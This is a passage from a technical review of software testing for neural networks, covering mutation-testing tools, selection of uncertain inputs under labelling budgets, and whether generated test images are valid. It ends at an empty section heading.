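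Other changes have too little effect. DeepMutation++ removes a layer only if its input and output have the same shape. In practice, it removed only dropout layers, which have no effect after training. Random noise is easier to adjust, but a large enough negative value reverses a weight's sign, and the tool then limits every altered weight to the range from −1 to 1. Kim and colleagues suspected that this limit left some mutants too close to the original to detect.

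MuFF's two alterations only shrink weights. The weight inhibitor picks 5 per cent of the weights at random and multiplies each by 1 − λ, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.3, a weight of 2.0 becomes 1.4. The neuron inhibitor picks neurons and shrinks all their outgoing weights in the same way. The tool then searches for the smallest λ that can be detected using the training data.

The table gives the sensitivities in per cent. The averages leave out alterations that produced no stable, killable mutants.

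| Mutants | Digits | Speakers | Gaze | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMutation++, average | 20 | 7 | 1 | 40 |
| DeepMutation++, noise only | 97 | 26 | 1 | 40 |
| DeepCrime, average | 85 | 47 | 26 | 50 |
| MuFF, weight inhibitor | 100 | 83 | 19 | 78 |
| MuFF, neuron inhibitor | 100 | 100 | 39 | 100 |

The MNIST results for DeepMutation++ support the idea that the search helps only when a small change in the setting makes a small change in the network. With a well-chosen setting, the old noise alteration reaches 97 per cent, while none of the tool's other alterations exceeds 2 per cent.

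Humbatova and colleagues suggested two other reasons for DeepCrime's high sensitivity: its mutants imitate real faults, and the damage happens before training. MuFF's mutants have neither property, yet their sensitivity averages 25 percentage points higher. Kim and colleagues also found that the two sets of mutants behave differently, since the strength of neuron responses differs more between the sets than within MuFF's.

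Some of these percentages are unreliable. The researchers assumed a sensitivity of 100 per cent whenever the search produced killable mutants with the strong suite but none with the weak one. In preliminary tests with different shares of altered weights, some perfect scores for gaze and steering arose because no candidate mutant was stable, so those scores don't show how easy the inputs were. Few alterations survived the filters, so the DeepCrime average for gaze is based on only three and the DeepMutation++ average for steering on two.

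The studies also disagree. DeepCrime's sensitivity on the steering program is 100 per cent in the original paper and 50 per cent here. Kim and colleagues give a sensitivity of zero for the MNIST alteration that makes two digit classes overlap, meaning the two suites scored the same. But Riccio and colleagues report that the weak suite missed this alteration at 97 per cent strength, although the full suite had a perfect mutation score. Differences in the filters or the statistical tests may explain this, but none of the papers discusses it.

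### The circularity

Humbatova and colleagues base sensitivity on the assumption that a suite of confident inputs is weak. They judge a mutant to be good if that suite misses it and the full suite detects it. Other researchers then judge suites by whether they detect those mutants. If confident inputs are good at exposing some important kind of fault, this procedure would not reveal it.

Suppose a fault makes the network read clearly written 7s as 1s. A weak suite full of clear 7s would expose the fault just as well as the strong suite, so the mutant would have a sensitivity of zero. A mutant that confuses only a few smudged digits could have a sensitivity of 100 per cent, although its fault is less serious. Something similar may explain why wrong labels in the speaker classifier's training data have a sensitivity of zero in Kim and colleagues' results, although DeepCrime includes this alteration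 because developers report such faults.

The scores are still meaningful despite the circularity. Training on a tenth of the data is a defect whatever anyone assumes about test suites, and the finding that digits classified with high confidence fail to expose it doesn't depend on those assumptions either. The circular step is treating a large gap between the suites as proof that the mutants are a good sample of what can go wrong.

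Humbatova and colleagues tried to confirm independently that their weak suites were weak. They measured the weak and strong suites with surprise adequacy and a finer version of neuron coverage, which counts the sections of each neuron's output range that a suite reaches. They report in one sentence, without giving figures, that the weak suites consistently scored lower.

This check was almost certain to pass because each weak suite is part of the corresponding strong suite, so it cannot reach a section that the strong suite misses. A random half of the strong suite would probably have scored lower too. The same applies to surprise adequacy if the researchers counted the intervals covered, as is usual. If they averaged the surprise values instead, a lower result would be more informative, but only about how typical the inputs are. Neither measure shows whether a suite finds faults, and both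 had mostly failed to distinguish Jahangirova and Tonella's easy and difficult suites of equal size.

### Fewer inputs as well as easier ones

The weak suites are also much smaller, with 48 per cent of the original inputs for digits, 51 per cent for speakers, 41 per cent for steering and 15 per cent for gaze. The experiments include no random suites of the same sizes, so they can't separate the effect of easy inputs from the effect of fewer inputs.

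The smaller size of the weak suite probably explains little of the fall in mutation score on MNIST. If a mutant made 50 more mistakes than the original on the 10,000 images, all on uncertain ones, a random half of the suite would contain about 25 of them and accuracy would still drop by half a percentage point, while the confident half would contain none. In Jahangirova and Tonella's experiment, cutting a random MNIST suite to a tenth of its size lowered the mutation score only from 76 to 54 per cent, so halving a suite seems unlikely to lower the score from 1.00 to 0.12. For gaze, the weak suite left out 85 per cent of the inputs and the score fell by only a third, so size could account for much more of the drop.

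### Comparing mutants with real faults

One way to avoid this circularity is to compare mutants with faults that people made. Ahmed and colleagues did this for DeepCrime and DeepMutation++ with 86 faults, using two measures. Coupling is the share of the inputs exposing a mutant that also expose the real fault. Overlap is the number of inputs that expose both, divided by the number that expose either. If 10 inputs expose a mutant, 20 expose the fault and 6 expose both, coupling is 6/10, or 0.6, and overlap is 6/24, or 0.25. They weighted each input by how often it exposed the defect over five training runs.

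DeepCrime's mutants had the highest median coupling for 56 of the 86 faults. Most of its alterations had a median coupling above 0.5, while the highest median for DeepMutation++ was about 0.5. Median overlap was low for both tools, at 0.15 to 0.25 for DeepCrime's alterations and below 0.20 for DeepMutation++. DeepCrime's mutants are therefore more realistic, but by a much smaller margin than the difference in sensitivity suggests. Ahmed and colleagues did not test MuFF, so it is not known whether its higher sensitivity comes with more realistic mutants.

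Searching for barely detectable mutants may not yield more realistic ones either. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* sorted DeepCrime mutants by how hard they were to kill and how closely they matched real faults. In two of the three fault collections, about a quarter of the mutants fell into each of the four combinations, so a hard-to-kill mutant was about as likely to be unrealistic as realistic.

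Even the real faults in Ahmed and colleagues' study may include loose reconstructions. In *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2024) checked 305 faults from five public collections against the original reports. Only 47 had realistic training data and matched the report in the faulty code, the fix and the data. The researchers then tried to reproduce 90 faults, including some for which they had relaxed the conditions on data, and succeeded with 49. Three of the five collections supplied 67 of the 86 faults that Ahmed and colleagues used.

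### Repairing a weak suite

Riccio and colleagues used their input generator, DeepMetis, to repair the weak MNIST and gaze suites, which had missed 71 and 38 mutants. They discarded any of these mutants that even the training data could not detect, which left 19 and 10. They then chose 12 of the MNIST mutants, one for each kind of alteration, and all 10 gaze mutants.

For MNIST, the tool converts a handwritten digit into a set of curves, moves one of the points that control their shape, and turns the result back into an image. It searches for images that a copy of the original classifier gets right and copies of the mutant get wrong. It uses five copies of the mutant because one copy may make mistakes that the others don't. It also favours images that differ from the ones it has already kept. For the gaze task, it changes details such as the lighting or the skin texture in a program that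 draws artificial eyes.

The average score on the chosen MNIST mutants rose from 0.02 to 0.89, with only 19 new images per mutant. For gaze it rose from 0.29 to 0.68, with 517 new images per mutant. Some mutants had no adjustable strength, so a suite either detected them or did not. In ten runs per mutant, the enlarged suites detected the five MNIST mutants of this type in 49 of 50 runs and the four gaze mutants in 23 of 40.

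Nineteen images are only 0.4 per cent of the enlarged MNIST suite. They are probably enough to produce a gap that passes the statistical test because nearly all copies of a network agree on the high-confidence digits. The copies' accuracies therefore hardly vary, and a gap of a few tenths of a percentage point can pass.

Much of the MNIST improvement did not require knowledge of the mutants. Riccio and colleagues also tried DeepJanus, an earlier tool that looks for pairs of similar inputs on either side of the original classifier's decision boundary. They added only the inputs that the original classifier labelled correctly. An average of eight such images raised the MNIST score from 0.02 to 0.61, which suggests that the weak suite mainly lacked a few images near the boundary. On gaze, 76 inputs from DeepJanus raised the score only from 0.29 to 0.33.

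To see whether the gain carried over to other mutants, the researchers set one mutant aside, added the inputs generated for other kinds of alteration, and checked whether the enlarged suite detected it. They repeated this for 23 mutants, with ten runs each, and the suites detected the mutant 82 per cent of the time. The rate was 90 per cent on MNIST, where the suites detected ten of the 13 mutants in every run. They detected one MNIST mutant, which behaved almost exactly like the original, in only one run of ten.

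The gaze suites succeeded in 71 per cent of runs. They detected a network trained with 46 per cent of its data missing in only one run of ten, and one trained for too few passes in three of ten. Each enlarged gaze suite gained between 4,197 and 4,779 inputs on average, more than the 4,000 it started with, so adding as many random inputs might have worked as well. The MNIST suites gained only about 110 images each, roughly 2 per cent, so extra size can't explain much of their success.

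All the mutants in this test, including those set aside, came from DeepCrime. In 2021 Riccio and colleagues knew of no public collection of reproducible real faults in neural networks. Ahmed and colleagues have since assembled a set of real faults, and the test could be repeated on them.

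## Choosing uncertain inputs under a labelling budget

Testers who collect real inputs usually have to pay people to label them. *DeepGini* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2019) reports that labelling ImageNet took more than 49,000 workers about nine years. A tester with 10,000 unlabelled inputs and money for 200 labels has to choose which 200 to label without knowing which inputs the classifier gets wrong.

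### Uncertainty, surprise, diversity and chance

DeepGini ranks inputs by how uncertain the classifier is about them. If the classifier gives the classes probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … ).

Each input's score is 1 minus the sum of the squared class probabilities in the classifier's output. For the output (0.5, 0.5), the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. For (0.9, 0.1) it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01), or 0.18, and for (0.99, 0.01) it is about 0.02. The tester labels the inputs with the highest scores.

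The score is the chance that two classes drawn at random with these probabilities would differ. This is not the chance of a misprediction, which for (0.9, 0.1) would be 10 per cent if the probabilities were accurate, but only the order of the scores matters for choosing inputs.

With two classes, DeepGini ranks inputs in the same order as confidence, but with more classes the orders can differ. The outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) both have a confidence of 0.5, but their DeepGini scores are 0.5 and 0.625. Entropy, an older measure that uses logarithms instead of squares, gives a ranking similar to DeepGini's.

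Feng and colleagues ordered the 10,000 MNIST test images by this score and measured how early a small network's mispredictions appeared. On their scale, the worst possible order gets 0 and the best gets 1. DeepGini reached 0.984. The best order based on neuron coverage or surprise coverage reached 0.658, and a random order would average 0.5.

Selecting uncertain inputs can fill a suite with near-duplicates, such as fifty smudged digits that could each be a 4 or a 9. Selecting for diversity means choosing inputs that differ from one another, so the suite would include only a few of those digits. Selecting for surprise favours inputs that produce unusual responses in the network. Random selection doesn't use the classifier at all and tends to reproduce the collection's mix of easy and hard inputs.

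### Fifteen methods and three aims

*Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 selection methods by how well each one finds faults, estimates accuracy and chooses data for retraining.

Their 13 models classify MNIST digits, sort film reviews into positive and negative, separate malicious Android apps from harmless ones, or steer a car. Thirteen of the 30 settings use ordinary test data. In the other 17, the test data are a mixture of ordinary and shifted inputs, with five kinds of shift:

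- **Corrupted:** inputs with damage such as blur, noise or typing errors.
- **Adversarial:** inputs altered by an attack.
- **Temporal:** apps from 2018 and 2019, for a classifier built on apps from 2017.
- **Natural:** similar inputs from another source, such as customer reviews instead of film reviews.
- **Label:** a changed class mix, such as 80 per cent positive reviews.

Each method selected suites of 50, 100, 150 and 200 inputs. Five of the methods need class probabilities or predicted classes, so they can't be used for steering. This leaves 1,640 combinations of method, setting and budget.

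The table gives averages over the 22 classification settings and the four budgets, so the average suite has 125 inputs. The last column is the gap, in percentage points, between accuracy on the suite and accuracy on the whole collection.

| Method | Mispredictions | Clusters | Accuracy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance surprise | 105.1 | 10.2 | 73.1 |
| DeepGini | 59.1 | 6.9 | 35.9 |
| Entropy | 58.6 | 7.1 | 35.5 |
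| Geometric diversity | 15.8 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Random | 15.6 | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Finer neuron coverage | 13.5 | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Neuron coverage | 8.6 | 2.2 | 13.8 |

Distance surprise found the most mispredictions in 21 of the 22 settings. DeepGini and entropy found nearly four times as many as random selection. Geometric diversity, which measures how varied the inputs' features are, did no better than chance at finding mispredictions or clusters.

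For the steering models, a misprediction is an angle that is wrong by more than a set limit, and the researchers averaged the counts over 11 limits from 0 to 25 degrees. Neuron coverage did best on these models, with 66.1 mispredictions per suite against 38.3 for random selection, and 11.9 clusters against 7.5. On the classifiers, it found barely half as many mispredictions as random selection.

### Clusters as a count of distinct faults

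Zhang and colleagues count faults by clustering similar mispredictions, as Aghababaeyan and colleagues did. They also repeated that study's retraining check on three clusters in each of the four datasets, using 85 per cent of a cluster's inputs for retraining and the rest for testing. Depending on the dataset, accuracy rose by 67 to 87 percentage points on the held-out part of the same cluster and by 16 to 32 points on other clusters. They conclude that each cluster is a unique fault, but the gains on other clusters suggest some overlap.

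A suite with more mispredictions can have fewer clusters of them. On ordinary film reviews, suites chosen by distance surprise contained about 120 mispredictions in 2.2 clusters, while random suites contained about 20 in 3.4 clusters. The clustering algorithm joins groups that touch, so extra mispredictions can merge two clusters by filling the gap between them. Suites chosen by DAT, which picks uncertain inputs from familiar data and random ones from unfamiliar data, had the most clusters, 6.9, from about 33 mispredictions.

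Some of the published cluster counts can't be right, however, so the misprediction counts are firmer evidence. In one Android setting, a method averages 14.75 clusters from 0.25 mispredictions, and one entry for steering is −0.75 clusters. The cluster counts for corrupted film reviews and customer reviews are identical for all 15 methods, although the inputs differ.

### A surprisingly good result for surprise

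Distance surprise's lead also needs checking. In a two-class task, the most uncertain inputs have probabilities close to 0.5, so a classifier should get about half of them wrong. DeepGini's results on film reviews fit this, with about 60 to 69 mispredictions in an average suite of 125 inputs. The suites chosen by distance surprise contained between 116 and 124 in seven of the eight review settings.

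One network misclassified 124 of the 125 selected reviews. Reversing its answers on those reviews would make 99 per cent of them correct, without using any labels. It would be remarkable if a score computed from unlabelled reviews could make this possible.

One possible explanation is that the software calculated surprise from each input's correct class instead of its predicted class. A mispredicted review probably produces a response close to those for training reviews of the wrong class and far from those of its own, so its surprise would be very high if measured from the correct class. Zhang and colleagues describe measuring distances to same-class and different-class neighbours, which is consistent with either calculation. If they used the correct class, the method would need the labels it is meant to save.

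Hu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, used the predicted class to define the measure and got a more modest result. They tested eight selection methods on ten image classifiers, with a budget of 10 per cent of the test images. They scored each suite by dividing its number of mispredictions by the most a suite of that size could contain. Distance surprise averaged 0.61, DeepGini 0.69 and random selection 0.14.

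The two studies report similar results on ordinary MNIST digits. In both, DeepGini beats distance surprise on the smallest network and falls slightly behind on a larger one, LeNet-5. The very large lead for distance surprise comes mostly from text, Android apps and shifted data. Zhang and colleagues advise testers to put surprising inputs first whenever they look for faults in a classifier, but that advice is premature until someone reproduces the result with predicted classes.

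### Finding failures or estimating accuracy

The methods that found the most mispredictions gave the worst estimates of accuracy. Random selection was off by 2.0 percentage points on average, DeepGini by 35.9 and distance surprise by 73.1.

Suppose a classifier is uncertain about 1,000 of 10,000 inputs and gets 300 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 180 wrong. That is 480 mispredictions in total, so its accuracy is 95.2 per cent. A random suite of 200 inputs would contain about 10 mispredictions. If the error rate among the 200 most uncertain inputs is at least 30 per cent, as it is among the 1,000, a suite of those 200 would contain at least 60 mispredictions, and the classifier would appear to be at most 70 per cent accurate.

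A tester can avoid this by choosing 100 inputs at random from the uncertain group and 100 from the confident group. The suite will contain about 30 mispredictions from the uncertain group and 2 from the confident group, so its raw accuracy is 84 per cent. But each uncertain input represents 10 inputs in the collection, and each confident one represents 90. Weighting the mispredictions accordingly gives 30 × 10 + 2 × 90 = 480 out of 10,000 inputs, which is the correct accuracy of 95.2 per cent.

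The mixed suite reveals three times as many mispredictions as a random one, and its weighted estimate is slightly more precise, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points compared with 1.5. The main risk comes from the confident group, where each misprediction changes the estimate by 0.9 points.

*DeepSample* gives a general formula for the misprediction rate when inputs have unequal chances of selection:

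(1 / nN) × Σ zᵢ / πᵢ.

Here N is the size of the collection, n is the number of draws, πᵢ is the chance of picking input i on each draw, and zᵢ is 1 if the classifier mispredicts input i and 0 otherwise. One sampling method makes πᵢ proportional to one minus the confidence. On each draw, an input with a confidence of 0.6 is then 40 times as likely to be picked as one with a confidence of 0.99, and a misprediction on it counts for a fortieth as much.

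The correction works only if every input the classifier might get wrong has some chance of being selected. DeepGini always selects the inputs at the top of its ranking, so those at the bottom have no chance, and weighting cannot account for the mistakes among them.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo introduced DeepEST, one of the 15 methods, in *Operation is the hardest teacher* (2021) to find failures and estimate accuracy at the same time. Some of its draws favour inputs likely to fail and others are random, so its accuracy estimate corrects for the inputs' unequal chances of selection. *Iterative Assessment and Improvement of DNN Operational Accuracy* (2023) applies the same approach and also uses the labelled failures to help improve the model.

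In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, DeepEST's accuracy estimates for classifiers were off by 22.7 points on average. But they define estimated accuracy as plain accuracy on the selected suite, so they apparently left out the correction for how DeepEST selects inputs. On the smallest digit network, DeepEST's suites contained 38 mispredictions in 125 inputs, or about 30 per cent, compared with a true rate of 5.1 per cent. The difference is almost exactly the error they report. Their result confirms that DeepEST finds failures, but not how well it estimates accuracy.

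They also conclude that methods which encourage diversity give the best estimates, and they count random selection among these. Random selection had the lowest average error, so testers have little reason to use a more elaborate method. On very accurate models, the measure barely separates good suites from useless ones. For a digit network with 98.7 per cent accuracy, a suite with no mispredictions overestimates accuracy by only 1.3 points, which is about the same error as the average random suite.

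### Retraining, shifts and budgets

For retraining the classifiers, the finer version of neuron coverage worked best, raising accuracy by an average of 4.37 percentage points. Geometric diversity raised it by 4.31 points, PACE, which picks representative inputs from clusters, by 4.15, and DeepGini by 3.59. On steering, PACE did best, with 5.25.

These averages depend heavily on a few settings. Retraining on attacked MNIST digits raised accuracy by more than 30 points with most methods, and this setting alone accounts for about 1.7 points of the 4.37-point average. On ordinary data, the gains were often close to zero or negative. Over all 30 settings, random selection gained 4.04 points on average and the best method gained 4.46.

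Retraining a classifier almost entirely on inputs it mispredicted can sharply reduce its accuracy. Suites chosen by distance surprise lowered accuracy by 23 points on the 2018 apps and 28 on the 2019 apps. For Android data, the researchers favoured retraining on the selected inputs alone, without the original training data. A suite of mispredictions then gives the model almost no examples of inputs it already classified correctly, so it can get worse at classifying them.

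The kind of shift made little difference to the rankings. Distance surprise still ranked first at finding faults in classifiers, and neuron coverage still ranked first in steering. The few exceptions were in estimating accuracy. Under label shift, for example, the estimates for classifiers were off by 1.06 points with cross-entropy sampling, which is meant to select inputs that produce network responses similar to those for the whole collection, and by 1.59 points with random selection.

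The labelling budget mattered a lot for retraining, but not much for finding faults or estimating accuracy. For retraining, a diversity method based on the spread of the inputs' features ranked last with 50 inputs and first with 200, and its average gain rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points. Zhang and colleagues also tried budgets of 500 to 1,000 on one film-review model, and distance surprise still found the most mispredictions.

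### Uncertain but right, confident but wrong

Selection by uncertainty assumes that a classifier's low-confidence predictions are more likely to be wrong. Hu and colleagues built images that break this assumption, some classified correctly with low confidence and others wrongly with high confidence. Their search program changed the contrast, brightness, blur or noise of real images, within limits meant to preserve the images' meaning, and kept the changes that brought an image closer to the intended result.

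For most datasets, an uncertain but correct image had a confidence of at most 0.5, with the runner-up class no more than 0.01 behind. A confident but wrong image had a confidence above 0.95. The researchers added enough of one kind to each test set to fill the labelling budget. The table shows the share of possible mispredictions that each method found, averaged over the ten classifiers.

| Method | Ordinary images | Uncertain but correct added | Confident but wrong added |
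|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| DeepGini | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.45 |
| ATS | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Distance surprise | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| PRIMA | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Random | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

When the collection included images that the classifier labelled correctly but with low confidence, choosing the lowest-confidence images did worse than random selection. Its score fell by 87 per cent, compared with an average fall of 52 per cent across all methods, including random selection. ATS was least affected, probably because it spreads its choices over different patterns of confusion between classes. PRIMA alters both the image and the network and checks whether the prediction changes, which may help it recognise correct predictions that are stable despite low confidence.

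Labelling these images is wasteful only if the tester is looking for mispredictions. The low-confidence suites that Shao and colleagues ran on mutants contained only such images.

The selection methods have a more serious weakness with images that the classifier gets wrong confidently, because the tester needs to find these mistakes. DeepGini and the lowest-confidence rule found almost none of them. Distance surprise found 9 per cent, the same as random selection.

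How far the scores fall depends partly on how many mistakes could be found within the budget, because each score is a fraction of that number. One MNIST network mislabelled 113 of 10,000 ordinary images, and DeepGini found about 107 of them with a budget of 1,000, for a score of 0.95. Adding 1,000 confident mistakes raised the number that could be found from 113 to about 1,000, so the same 107 finds gave a score of 0.11, which is what Hu and colleagues report. A CIFAR-100 network already made more than 2,300 mistakes, so the budget set the limit both before and after the addition, and DeepGini scored 0.79 both times. In both cases, DeepGini was no worse at finding the old mistakes but missed the new ones.

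Hu and colleagues report an average fall of 39.8 per cent for confident mistakes. For two methods, they calculated the fall from starting scores of 0.93 and 0.76, but their earlier results give 0.47 and 0.25. With the earlier scores, the average fall would be about 26 per cent. The journal version, *Assessing the robustness of test selection methods for deep neural networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), again reports falls of up to 86.85 per cent and identifies the same two weaknesses.

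The researchers also retrained the classifiers on the selected images. With ordinary images, accuracy rose by 2.7 points on average. It rose by 1.5 points when the collection contained confident mistakes, and fell by 0.3 when it contained uncertain but correct images. In that last case, 55 of 80 retrained models lost accuracy.

Part of this loss came from the test's design, because the researchers put half of the constructed images in the set they used to measure accuracy. The original classifier got all the uncertain ones right, but by a tiny margin, so almost any change to its weights could make it misclassify some of them. These uncertain images made up about one in eleven test images, so misclassifying half of them would lower accuracy by more than 4 points. Even retraining on randomly selected images lowered accuracy by 1 point on average.

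### Looking for mistakes the classifier is sure about

Confident mistakes can occur without a special search program. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ordered test inputs with 22 existing methods and scored each order by how early the mispredictions appeared. DeepGini scored 88.7 on ordinary photographs of house numbers, but only 50.3, close to the score of about 50 for a random order, when half of the images had been altered by an attack.

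A strong attack can push an image far past the decision boundary, where the classifier is confident again, while weaker or different attacks may leave it near the boundary. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, DeepGini still found 118 mispredictions in an average suite of 125 on attacked MNIST digits. A tester therefore can't assume that uncertainty will either reveal attacks or miss them.

Li and colleagues' method, DuFP, combines two scores for each test input, both based on the training inputs that produce similar responses in the network. The ambiguity score is the estimated probability of the runner-up class divided by that of the predicted class. The atypicality score is high when few training inputs of the predicted class lie nearby. DuFP takes the logarithm of each score, rescales both to the range 0 to 1, and normally weights ambiguity at 0.8 and atypicality at 0.2.

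For example, suppose two inputs both have an ambiguity of 0.3, but one resembles the training data, with an atypicality of 0.2, and the other is very unusual, with an atypicality of 1. Ambiguity alone would rank them equally, but their combined scores are 0.28 and 0.44, so the tester would label the unusual one first. An input on the boundary, with an ambiguity of 0.9 and an atypicality of 0.3, would score 0.78 and come before both.

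The researchers tested DuFP on four image and two text datasets, each in an ordinary, a corrupted and an attacked version. It ranked first in 14 of the 18 cases and second in the other four. On ordinary data it beat DeepGini by 0.5 to 4.9 points. The gain was about 15 points on attacked house-number and FashionMNIST images, but less than 1 point on attacked ImageNet photographs. The researchers did not test DuFP on the images that Hu and colleagues constructed.

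Simple measures of uncertainty otherwise performed well. Entropy and the gap between the top two probabilities had the same average rank as the best of the newer methods that DuFP was meant to improve on, and took less than a tenth of a second. DuFP took between 11 seconds and 19 minutes and needed access to the training data. The surprise methods mostly scored between 50 and 60, but Li and colleagues used them to choose inputs that covered different intervals of surprise instead of taking the most surprising inputs first, so their results don't settle the disagreement over distance surprise.

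Other researchers rely less on the classifier's output, or avoid it altogether. In *DeepGD* (2023), Aghababaeyan and colleagues warn that uncertainty is a poor guide when a model has had too little training. *TopoMap* (2025) describes a method that uses only features of the inputs, without the model's probabilities or internal responses.

Selecting for atypicality also misses some faults. A handwritten 7 that looks exactly like the 1s in the training data would be neither ambiguous nor unusual, so DuFP would put it near the end of the list. Including some randomly chosen inputs in the suite gives the tester at least a small chance of finding it.

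## Whether transformed and out-of-distribution inputs are fair tests

A tester who can't find enough difficult inputs can make some, as Shao and colleagues did for their augmented suite. But a wrong answer on a manufactured input may not be the classifier's fault. Ordinary programs often check their inputs, as when a square-root function returns an error for a negative number. A classifier of animal photographs has no such check, and will return the name of an animal for a picture of a car. In *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, Riccio and Tonella (2022) define an input as valid if a person who knows the task can confidently give it one of the task's labels.

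### How an augmented input is made

The tester starts from a seed, a labeled image that the classifier gets right. A program alters the seed's pixels and gives the new image the seed's label. If the classifier gives the new image any other label, the tester counts a failure. Usually nobody looks at the new image, so the count is right only if the change was too small to alter the true label.

To rotate an image by an angle θ, the program goes through the pixels of the new image one by one. For the pixel at (x, y), measured from the centre, it takes the brightness of the old image at

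(x cos θ + y sin θ, −x sin θ + y cos θ),

and averages the nearest pixels if that point falls between them. A 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but a 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9. The upside-down image is valid, because people can label it with confidence, but the copied label is wrong. A classifier that answers "9" is right, and the tester records an error.

Cropping keeps part of a picture and enlarges it to the original size. If a dog is near the edge of a photograph, the cropped version may show only grass, and then no animal label fits.

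Blurring replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its neighbours. Suppose a digit has two parallel white strokes, each two pixels wide, with a one-pixel black gap between them. If white is 255 and black is 0, averaging over 3-by-3 pixel squares gives both strokes and the gap a brightness of 170, so the gap disappears. The same effect could close the open sides of a small 3 and turn it into an 8.

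Noise adds a random number to each pixel. On the same scale, changes of about 5 are hard to see and changes of about 200 can hide the digit completely. Riccio and Tonella point out that some generators limit each change but not the total, so repeated small changes can ruin an image.

### Checking images against the training data

Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, used a variational autoencoder to check generated images automatically. This kind of network compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. The researchers trained it on the same images as the classifier, so it should rebuild similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. They counted an image as invalid if its estimated probability of being rebuilt was below a cut-off, and they chose the cut-off that best separated ordinary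 test images from unrelated ones. The unrelated images were FashionMNIST clothes for the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

They tested three generators on four classifiers for each dataset. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers part of the image, DLFuzz adds faint noise, and DeepConcolic searches for inputs that activate chosen neurons. On average, 42 per cent of the generated images failed this validity check, including all of DeepConcolic's.

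The result depends heavily on the model that does the checking. The autoencoder rejected 36 to 46 per cent of DLFuzz's digits for three of the MNIST classifiers, but less than 1 per cent for the fourth. PixelCNN++, a model that calculates an image's probability directly, rejected all of DLFuzz's digits. Both models were almost perfect at telling digits from clothes, but that is much easier than deciding whether a slightly noisy digit is still acceptable.

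Dola and colleagues argue that invalid images waste the time of developers, who have to look through the reported failures, and that they inflate coverage. In one example, a hundred valid DeepXplore images activated 36 of a small network's 52 neurons, and adding a hundred invalid ones raised the total to 42. Adding a hundred more valid images might also have raised the total, but the example doesn't include that comparison.

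They also changed DeepXplore to favour images to which the autoencoder assigned a high probability. It then produced more than five times as many valid MNIST images from the same seeds, and about 1.6 times as many for SVHN. The autoencoder both guided the search and determined which images counted as valid, so these gains may not reflect what people would accept.

### What people saw in the images

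Riccio and Tonella asked people to judge images from five test generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a network that generates images, while DeepJanus reshapes a digit's curves, as DeepMetis does. Each tool made 100 images of the digit 5 for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. All except DeepJanus also made 20 images of pizzas for ImageNet. Every image had changed the classifier's answer, so the tools would have reported them all as failures.

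The researchers recruited 220 assessors online. Two assessors judged each image, choosing a label or saying that none applied. The researchers dropped images if the two disagreed about validity. The table shows the percentage of remaining images that were valid and the percentage of valid images that kept the seed's label.

| Generator | MNIST, valid | MNIST, label kept | SVHN, valid | SVHN, label kept | ImageNet, valid | ImageNet, label kept |
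|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 | 90 | 94 |
| DLFuzz | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 | 100 | 95 |
| Sinvad | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 | 60 | 83 |
| Feature Perturbations | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 | 100 | 100 |
| DeepJanus | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 | – | – |

Changed labels were a bigger problem than invalid inputs. People accepted 90 per cent of Sinvad's images as house numbers, but only 9 per cent of those still looked like a 5. Only about eight in every hundred failures that Sinvad reported on SVHN were therefore real mistakes. In many of the other cases, the classifier may have identified the new digit correctly.

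DLFuzz adds very little noise, so it is surprising that only half of its valid house numbers kept their label. Many SVHN photographs are small and blurry, and some include parts of neighbouring digits, so people may have misread the originals too. The researchers give no results for unaltered 5s, which would have settled this. They also used only one digit and one kind of food, so other classes could give quite different figures.

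### How well automatic checks agree with people

The same study compared people's judgements with those of two automatic validators, the autoencoder method of Dola and colleagues and SelfOracle, which sets its cut-off using only the training images. The validators agreed with people 78 per cent of the time on average, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because people judged most of the images valid, and a rule that accepted every image would have agreed with them 88 per cent of the time, averaged in the same way. Of the images whose validity people agreed on, Dola and colleagues' validator rejected 256, but people had judged only 40 of those invalid. SelfOracle rejected 136, of which people had judged 29 invalid. Neither validator rejected any of the 19 MNIST images or 6 ImageNet images that people had judged invalid.

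The validators fail because they check whether an image resembles the training data, while people judge whether they can recognise what it shows. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so faint grey noise makes a digit unusual without making it hard to read. ImageNet is so varied that an autoencoder trained on it can rebuild almost anything, including a jumble of realistic textures. DeepJanus generated house numbers in black and white, unlike the colour photographs in SVHN. Both validators rejected all 46 of the generated images that people could recognise as house numbers.

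The 42 per cent that Dola and colleagues report is therefore an estimate of the share of generated images that differ from the training data. The share that were unreadable is probably lower, at least for DLFuzz, since Riccio and Tonella's assessors found all of that tool's MNIST digits valid.

Newer studies often combine automatic checks with human judgement. *XMutant* (2025) checked digits with SelfOracle and human assessors. It had ChatGPT label each altered film review five times as positive, negative or invalid. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) used active learning, in which a program picks examples for people to label and learns from their answers.

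### Inputs from unseen classes

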